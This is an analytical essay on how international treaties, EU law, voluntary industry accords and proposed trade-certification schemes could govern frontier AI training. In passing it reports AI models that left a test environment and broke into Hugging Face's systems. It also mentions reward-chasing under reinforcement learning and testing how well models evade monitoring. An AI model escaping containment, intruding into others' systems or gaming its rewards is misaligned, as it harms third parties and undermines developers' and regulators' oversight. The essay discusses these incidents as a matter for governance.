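Defenders of the concession can answer that every party has to do something about private AI, which is more than international law required before. A treaty that only European states joined would also have added little, since most of them are in the EU and already have stricter rules. This is a good argument if the concession brings in other states. The page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and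 Japan, but so far only the EU has ratified the treaty, on May 15, 2026.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. No EU country has signed separately from the EU, so those three will probably have to come from the organisation's 19 non-EU members, 15 of which have signed.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, explains that ratification may be slow because it takes parliamentary time and new legislation. It also reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law". The treaty is binding in form, but for now it works mainly as a signal, and a government gains a reputation for supporting AI rules as soon as it signs. But signatories already have a duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

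Only three signatories have said how they will treat companies:

- Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, without qualification.
- Ukraine chose other appropriate measures.
- The EU will apply them to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, through its AI Act.

The EU's list leaves out developing a model. Even the EU, the strongest supporter of covering companies, has therefore tied its commitment to the European market, and a company that trains a model in the EU but sells it only elsewhere appears not to be covered. Three declarations are too few to show which option states prefer, and the other 18 signatories don't have to choose until they ratify.

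### The EU AI Act's reach over foreign developers

The AI Act is EU law, so it binds the 27 member states without further choice on their part. It applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) on the EU market, regardless of where the developer is based or trained the model. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it sells there.

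The EU is regulating access to its own territory, as a port state does when it inspects a foreign ship. A developer can avoid the AI Act by staying out of the EU market, but it then gives up customers in 27 countries.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A developer whose model exceeds the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. These include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

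These duties only partly cover training. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and the EU can't license a training run in advance. But a developer that plans to sell in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will reach the threshold. Developers usually know how much compute they have booked, so the notice can be due during the run.

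These EU rules don't apply to a model that never goes on sale in the EU, and the developer doesn't always decide whether it does. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, published by the Swedish outlet Dagens PS when enforcement began, noted that US export restrictions had stopped Anthropic's Mythos model because of its cyber capabilities. The EU is therefore least certain to have jurisdiction over the models that a government considers most dangerous.

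### Signing the EU's code of practice

A developer can show that it complies with these duties by signing a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

Most leading developers in Europe and the United States signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

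A developer that signs opts in to a method of compliance. The duties themselves apply whether or not it signs, to Meta as much as to OpenAI, and xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. A developer is not fined for refusing to sign, but it must explain to the Commission how its own measures satisfy the law and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

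The maximum fine for breaching the law itself is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, several times the estimated $140 million cost of the training run in the test case. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which might cost it more than the fine.

This design avoids much of the problem with voluntary codes because a company gains little by declining. It depends on a regulator that can tell whether a company's alternative measures are good enough.

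The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

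It has few people to do that. The evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Dagens PS cites an AI researcher's estimate that the work needs more than 150 people, and attributes the slow recruitment to the EU's rigid pay scales. In the same article, a member of the European Parliament warned that Washington might also treat enforcement as an attack on American companies.

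The EU can also be slow to learn what happens inside a foreign developer. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Jurisdiction over the company gave regulators the right to question it, but they first had to know about the incident.

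### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes what each company promised to set up:

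1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. They also have to prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

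The accord creates no legal duties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee it. He did not specify what the committee could do.

Under the accord, a company chooses whether to sign and, if it does, which auditor to use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD did not sign either, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text begins with what "every company" training frontier models should do but ends by committing only "each of our companies", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. No Chinese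 or European developer signed.

On paper, the accord goes further into training than the Council of Europe treaty does, since its first promise includes monitoring models as they are trained. But it doesn't define a frontier model or set a level of danger at which a company must stop. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had earlier made a firmer promise on this point at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

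Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU's code. Meta's reasons may be partly political, but the accord also requires much less. It leaves the controls to the company, requires no report to a regulator and doesn't cover copyright. High participation in a voluntary scheme is therefore weak evidence that the scheme constrains anyone. The promises might still gain some legal force, because US consumer and securities law can penalise a company for misleading public statements, and the accord says governments may later turn its steps into law.

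### Limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed that companies also agree on how capable their models may become. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal does not specify a figure for any limit or a body to enforce the limits.

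To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a text has *N* pieces, and that the model gave each correct piece a probability *p* before seeing it. Then:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all *N* pieces )

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often report the loss, the expression inside the outer brackets, which falls as perplexity falls.

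Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not become outdated as algorithms improve, but checking it would depend more on the developer's cooperation. An inspector can estimate compute by counting chips and hours, but would have to run the model to measure perplexity.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but considered loss inadequate as the only basis for a limit. These figures describe a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for results such as correct answers or working code, which can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

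The figures for several OpenAI models show the problem. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives them in its summary of Kaplan's article, and the capability scores come from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score or pursue goals its developers did not intend.

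Companies could also manipulate perplexity as a measure of capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it is. The paper still considers a perplexity limit better than none and suggests that it could form part of a larger set of rules.

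Kaplan proposes combining several checks instead. Developers would test what finished models can do and how well those models can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up AI research, and let outside auditors work inside the company. They would also wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less. A treaty with a licensing threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have missed most of the models that one of the leading developers released this year.

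A voluntary limit exposes the companies that accept it to competition from those that don't. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security. According to Anews, it now argues that common standards would let a cautious developer pause this work without falling behind its rivals. Companies could agree to a limit that would apply only once every major rival had accepted it. That would protect the first to sign, but any one rival could then block the limit, as each of the 44 states named in the test-ban treaty can keep that treaty from taking effect. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also raise antitrust problems unless a government approved it.

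Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded that companies can't solve this by themselves. In an essay published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, he announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He also called for US federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes his view that law is "the only way to ensure widespread compliance". A federal law would bind American companies but leave the regulation of developers elsewhere to their own governments.

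### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China suggested basing the organization in that city. President Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November. China presented the organization as open to countries generally, with particular attention to developing countries that have little AI industry. That would make it easier to join than the Council of Europe treaty, which China could join only by invitation.

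Under the 2025 plan, members would cooperate on AI development, help narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and work towards common rules and standards. The plan did not include submitting their companies' training runs for approval, and the organisation has no power to license, inspect or stop them. Countries choose whether to join and then how far to follow any standards that emerge.

Such a body could still affect training indirectly. Countries that rely on it for technology or expertise might adopt its standards in their own laws, which would bind companies there. It could also bring together governments that the United States and Europe have not included in their own arrangements. A treaty with real powers would need many of these governments because they host data centres. But a member that wanted to give the organisation jurisdiction over training would have to accept a new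 and much more demanding agreement.

### How far each arrangement reaches private developers

| Arrangement | Who makes the choice | What it means for a private developer | Whether it covers training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | Each state, when it joins and when it files its declaration | Only what national law requires | Rarely, because of the research exemption |
| EU AI Act | The developer, by selling in the EU | Direct duties, with fines | In part, through notices and records |
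| EU code of practice | The developer | An accepted way to comply with the Act | In part, through risk assessments |
| White House accord | The developer | A public promise with no set penalty | Yes, through the company's own controls |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | The developer | A promise not to pass a limit too early | Yes, if developers agree on limits |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Each state | No direct duties | No |

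The Act is the only one of these arrangements that can fine a developer that does not want to take part, and only if there is a sale in the EU. A company could train a model outside the EU, use it only for its own research, sign nothing, and have no duties under any of them. This is realistic because a developer that wants AI to speed up its own research has reason to use its strongest model privately first.

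## Certifying countries and restricting trade with the rest

The EU can penalise a developer only if the developer wants to sell there. Many countries acting together could make staying out of their markets much more expensive, and could put pressure on governments as well as companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for a new organisation that would assess how each country regulates AI. Its members would restrict AI trade with countries whose regulation fell short.

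### The 2023 proposal

The International AI Organization (IAIO) would work in five steps:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI.
2. The organisation assesses countries, not companies. A country passes if it has put the standards into law and can enforce them, and it then counts as a certified jurisdiction.
3. Members bar imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
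4. Members may also refuse to sell those countries chips, models and other AI technology.
5. In a stricter version, a country must adopt these trade bars itself to obtain certification.

Trager and colleagues sketch standards based on three licences. A developer would need one licence to train large models at all and another for each model trained above a threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. 1,000 chips like those in the test case take 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the two example thresholds are consistent with each other.

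National regulators would issue the licences and check the companies. A small country that lacked experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries oversee their airlines, but it can't ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessments against the same standards and can bar all of a country's airlines from the United States if the country fails. A well-run airline is then barred along with the bad ones, so it has a reason to press its government for better oversight. A careful AI developer in an uncertified country would be in the same position.

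Belfield's chip agreement mainly threatens a country's supply of chips. The IAIO would also threaten a country's sales, so it could put pressure on one that makes its own chips.

### Enforcement as a condition of certification

International agreements often rely on members to punish a violator, but a member that does so loses trade and invites retaliation. Each member would rather leave the punishment to the others, so often nobody acts.

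Under the stricter version, a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certification, and with it access to the other members' markets. Members would have to organise a rule change to prevent a punishment, instead of having to organise each punishment. Trager and colleagues argue that this partly reverses the usual problem, because inaction would lead to enforcement.

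They acknowledge that governments would find this version harder to accept at first. If an important market left, other members might also stop enforcing the bars, and the agreement could shrink to its voluntary form or collapse.

The condition also leaves the decision to withdraw certification from a non-compliant member as political as before. If the organisation wouldn't withdraw it from a powerful member, the automatic penalties against that member would never begin.

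### Trade secrets and military AI

An international inspector could learn how a leading developer trains its models and pass that knowledge on to a rival. The proposal reduces this risk by keeping international inspectors out of the leading companies. American officials would check American developers, Chinese officials would check Chinese ones, and the IAIO would assess the regulators.

The standards could still reveal secrets. If a developer finds a method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold, the compute threshold should fall, but explaining why would alert competitors. A government could recommend the lower threshold without giving its reasons, or brief a few trusted officials in confidence, as some do when they share intelligence with the IAEA. Trager and colleagues expect that governments would sometimes withhold the information anyway.

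Protecting secrets in this way makes cheating harder to detect. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact between the two countries doesn't need trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and has serious enough consequences for the cheater. The IAIO could make the consequences serious, but each country would depend heavily on the other's regulator to report what developers there were doing.

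The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. Trager and colleagues give three reasons:

- Private companies lead the field. In 2022 US companies invested about $47 billion in AI, against about $3 billion from the US government.
- Governments already have workable models for regulating civilian industries across borders.
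- Arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian rules should not have to wait for it.

These are good reasons to start with civilian AI, but a government could escape the rules by taking over a company's largest training run, much as it could use the defence exemption in the Council of Europe treaty.

### The 2026 version

In December 2026 Trager returned to the idea in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which the Greek news site Zougla published in translation. Leaders or ministers would found the organisation by declaration rather than treaty, so it could begin within months. Its standards could forbid models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision.

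A declaration creates no treaty obligations, so members could update a standard without waiting for ratifications. But a member could also leave without giving the year's notice required to leave the International Criminal Court. The trade bars would get their legal force from each country's own laws.

The organisation could easily check whether a country had adopted the standards, because laws are public. Checking whether companies obey them would be harder. According to a summary of the essay by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, companies that rent out chips and servers would monitor their customers and report violations, much as banks report suspicious payments. If every member imposed this duty, a provider would not lose customers to a less strict competitor in another member country.

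The United States and China would get permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but they would not be exempt from the rules. In practice, consensus could let either country block a finding against itself. Trager would start without them if necessary. He admits that the scheme could not stop secret government programmes unless members tracked chips and inspected sites. He sees it as preparation for a stronger treaty body.

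### The Financial Action Task Force

Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. FATF assesses whether governments have suitable laws and enforce them, but doesn't inspect banks itself.

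FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. A country on the grey list has agreed to fix its problems by set dates. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* names 22 countries and territories on it in February 2026. U.S. Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force’s June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* records two additions and two removals. Four more removals in October left 18. The black list contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to require extra checks on dealings with all three, and to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

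The lists work through national law and banks' caution. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* explains that US banks' duties come from US law, and that the grey list alone does not require extra checks on every customer linked to a grey-listed country. But a bank that mishandles a risky customer could face billions of dollars in fines or lose the relationships it needs to process dollar payments. Many banks therefore stop dealing with blacklisted countries.

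Côte d'Ivoire shows how a country leaves the grey list. FATF listed it in October 2024, and the government agreed to an action plan. The government strengthened bank supervision, made it easier to find out who owns companies, and increased money-laundering investigations. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* reports that FATF checked the reforms on site and removed the country in October 2026.

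Research suggests that the lists change laws and impose economic costs. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing faster, and attributed much of the effect to market pressure. In the International Monetary Fund's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Countries aren't grey-listed at random, so some of that fall may reflect problems they already had.

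### Paper compliance and unequal rules

Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But having the right laws does not mean that they work. In October 2026, FATF's president said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries were rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Trager and colleagues also note that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has declined. An AI body that mostly read statutes could likewise certify a country whose regulator had never visited a data centre.

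Critics also say the system harms poor countries. These countries have fewer officials to carry out complicated reforms, and banks may find it cheaper to drop customers there than to check them. FATF has urged governments not to let the extra checks on Myanmar disrupt aid or the money migrants send home. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* reports that FATF has also agreed to tailor its assessments to countries with less capacity.

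A third complaint is that 40 members write rules for about 200 countries and territories. None of the 18 on the grey list is a member in its own right. Members can be listed too, as Türkiye was until 2024 and South Africa until 2025. The United States has never been on either list, although a 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. Firms in rich countries broke the identification rules more often than firms in tax havens.

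Ramos makes a similar complaint about AI governance in *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, pointing out that countries joining the Global Partnership on AI must endorse principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, even if they had no say in them.

The comparison with FATF has a larger weakness. FATF's lists are powerful because banks need access to dollars and because the United States supports the system. In AI, the United States controls much of the technology that other countries need, but it would also be one of the main countries the IAIO would regulate. If the United States opposed the IAIO, the organisation would lose its strongest source of pressure.

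### Trade bans in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

Two treaties show that governments can also write trade bans into binding law. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to non-parties starting in 1993. They also banned imports from non-parties of certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

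Every UN member has since joined the Montreal Protocol. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes much of this to the trade restrictions, because they stopped outsiders from taking over the business that parties gave up. It also helped that substitutes became available and that a fund helped developing countries pay to switch. Trager and colleagues note that US industry is thought to have supported the treaty partly because it wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules.

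The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bars its parties from supplying non-parties with the most dangerous chemicals. Since 2000 it has also banned trade with non-parties in a second group of chemicals, which have some industrial uses. American chemical companies urged the US Senate to approve the treaty partly because they feared losing exports. More than 190 states are now parties, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea are not. Syria joined in 2013 because the US threatened military action, not because it needed the trade. A trade ban therefore seems to work best on governments that value trade more than the weapon.

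AI imports are harder to block than imports of physical goods such as refrigerators. The IAIO's import ban would cover goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, which could mean any product whose designers used a banned model. The ozone treaty's parties considered a similar ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. An AI treaty would probably have to ban only the models and paid access to them.

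Restrictions on access can be hard to target. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

### Whether trade law allows the bars

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must not normally treat similar products differently because of where they come from. A bar on AI from uncertified countries does exactly that, so it needs an exception. Trager and colleagues think it could qualify on several grounds:

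- The main agreements on goods and services allow measures needed to protect life or health, unless they discriminate arbitrarily or are disguised protectionism.
- Both agreements also let a state protect its essential security interests.
- A separate agreement on technical barriers favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

WTO judges decide whether a trade measure is necessary by weighing how important its goal is, how much it contributes to that goal, how much trade it restricts, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI safety to count as an important goal. The other factors would depend on the measure's design, and a ban on every product made with the help of AI would be much harder to defend than a ban on unlicensed frontier models.

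A close precedent is the WTO dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because the United States expected other countries to copy its own programme. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that let countries use different methods if these were comparably effective. The IAIO would probably be legally safer if it also judged countries by results and let any country apply for certification.

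The security exception is less certain. In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges can review whether the conditions for using it, such as an emergency in international relations, are met. A coalition might struggle to show that a risk from future models is already an emergency.

Trade law may not decide whether a coalition can restrict trade with outsiders. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can usually block the ruling by appealing. This would help a coalition keep its restrictions, but would also leave its members with little legal protection if a powerful outsider retaliated.

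### When a country gains by joining

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows why the size of the coalition matters. Suppose a country joins if

*q* × *m* > *c*

where *q* is the certified share of the world market, *m* is the value of the country's AI trade, and *c* is its cost of complying. The left side is the trade that the country would lose by staying out.

| Country | *m* | *c* | Joins once *q* passes |
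|---|---|---|---|
| Large trader | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Small trader | 20 | 30 | Never |
| Small trader whose costs aid has halved | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Large trader facing retaliation that costs 40 | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |

The small trader never joins without help, because even a worldwide coalition could take away only 20. With the chip bar, it would join once *q* passed 0.5 if the members controlled all the chips it needed and those chips were worth another 20 to it.

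One country joining can also lead others to join. If the founders have 25% of the market, the large trader stays out. If another country with 6% joins, *q* rises to 0.31 and the large trader joins too, which increases the pressure on everyone else. Similarly, a large market leaving can lead other members to leave, which is the collapse that Trager and colleagues worry about.

### The United States and China

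The calculation is least likely to favour compliance for large states that can supply themselves. American and Chinese developers would keep their home markets whatever other countries did, so only their foreign trade counts towards *m*. Either government could also see a very large disadvantage in complying if it feared that stricter rules would let the other country get ahead.

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. Computing capacity isn't the same as market share, but a state with as much of it as the US could train and run its own models for a long time. If that state stayed out, other countries would also face less pressure to join. If 40% of the world market stayed outside, *q*, the share inside, could never exceed 0.6, and a country that would join only at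 0.7 would stay out too.

Neither country is fully self-sufficient. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* notes that even ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. But Germany, like the Netherlands, would be reluctant to cut off the United States.

The import bar would also hurt the members. Ramos cites Stanford University's count of 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. A coalition that barred models from both countries would give up most of the best ones, and its own companies would complain. The threat of a bar would be more believable if the members had good alternatives or if it covered only a few dangerous models.

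Trager expects American and Chinese companies to follow the rules so that they can keep selling in Europe, India, Japan and elsewhere. But if the organisation certifies only countries, an American company could not obtain certification while the United States stayed out, however careful the company was. It would have to train its models abroad, or the members would have to make exceptions for individual companies.

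Another proposal avoids this problem. LaForge and Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A company could meet those conditions even if its government refused to take part. But the members would have to check foreign companies directly, which brings back the problem of trade secrets.

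Retaliation could keep a coalition small. The United States has threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada goes ahead with a trade deal with China, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t fall for the middle-power mirage*. China could also offer uncertified countries another market. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). That organisation doesn't restrict trade, but countries would lose less by staying outside the IAIO if there were a separate bloc with its own chips and models.

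### The test case with certification

Suppose A, C and D are certified jurisdictions, B is not, and a company trains a model in B. A, C and D would all have to bar the model. D could require every frontier model to have a licence from a certified jurisdiction's regulator, which a model trained in B would not have. D would then not need to measure the training compute. The company might falsely claim that it had trained the model in A, so A's regulator would have to compare its licences with data-centre records.

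The stricter version would also give C a better reason to refuse the $3 billion chip order. If C exports AI products worth $50 billion a year and the other members buy 60% of them, selling to B could put $30 billion of yearly exports at risk, because C could lose its certification.

Country A would keep its certification while its company trained in Country B, unless the standards included a duty based on nationality or control, like the one in the seabed example.

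B's choice depends on who uses its data centres. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips earn about $1.75 billion a year. If customers who sell in certified jurisdictions provide 60% of that, B would risk losing about $1.05 billion a year by staying out. It would gain by joining if the cost of compliance, plus the revenue lost from any customers who came to avoid a licence, were less than this.

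The drafters must also decide how to treat a country that the organisation has not yet assessed. Under the 2023 proposal, B is outside the certified market until it applies and passes. Under FATF-style lists, B could trade freely until the organisation listed it. FATF updates its lists three times a year, so a 29-day training run could begin and end between two meetings. Trager's 2026 version would both certify countries that meet the standards and flag those that don't, so it would need a rule for countries that are neither certified nor flagged.

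Like the sales ban modelled on port inspections, certification would have little effect if the company wanted the model only for its own research.

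## Coalitions that act against AI projects outside their membership

Certification and trade restrictions put pressure on a country only if it wants to trade. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would go further and let its members sabotage or destroy AI chips in a country that had never joined, if other pressure failed.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would stop anyone from building it until the dangers had been dealt with, which might take decades. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will for this today.

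### What members would have to do

The draft sorts training runs by size:

- It prohibits any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of a model that existed before the agreement, the limit is 10²³ FLOP.
- For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the plan in advance and submit the code and data for review. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, at the data centre.
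- It leaves smaller runs alone.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold below the level they expected to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, to leave a margin for better algorithms. To protect that margin, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

Members would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a smaller, unmonitored group would find it very hard to break the ban.

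### A council of two

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council. The council would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

The council can amend the agreement by its own consensus, and the draft gives other parties no right to object. A party that dislikes an amendment would have to accept it or leave, whereas under the shipping rules it could refuse the amendment and stay in the treaty.

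If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately. The change lasts 30 days unless a council member vetoes it. After 30 days it expires unless the council approves it. The 29-day run in the test case would just fit within that period.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, had a much broader council. Its 15 members would have been the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, with one vote each and no vetoes. A training run between the two thresholds would also have been approved if the new agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend the deadline. The later draft requires explicit approval. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council as faster and more flexible, and leave its final membership to negotiation.

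A challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, needs consensus between the council's two members, the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft relies instead on the two countries' intelligence agencies watching each other, with inspectors from both countries at monitored sites. That might satisfy both governments, but a third country could not force an inspection of either.

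### Nationals and companies abroad

A developer might respond to the ban by moving its research to a non-party. Article VIII therefore forbids parties to fund, host, supervise, teach or otherwise help with banned research. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. If all three countries were parties, each would have to prevent its part of the work.

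MIRI describes the draft agreement's research bans as applying to people and organisations wherever they go, so a researcher who moved to a non-party would still risk arrest. Nationality is a well-established ground for such a rule. But the draft itself is less clear, because it requires each party to stop banned research by entities "within its jurisdiction" and does not mention nationals abroad. The wording could be fixed by adding nationals abroad and foreign subsidiaries that a party's companies control.

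### Pressure on countries that stay out

MIRI would first offer countries inducements to join. Members could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less of the cost of monitoring. Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state, could declare itself bound and admit inspectors without formally joining. It already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

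Countries that still refused would lose their supply of AI chips and of the machines that make them. They could rent monitored chips in member countries, but their own chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members could also bar these countries' AI services, impose sanctions and refuse visas.

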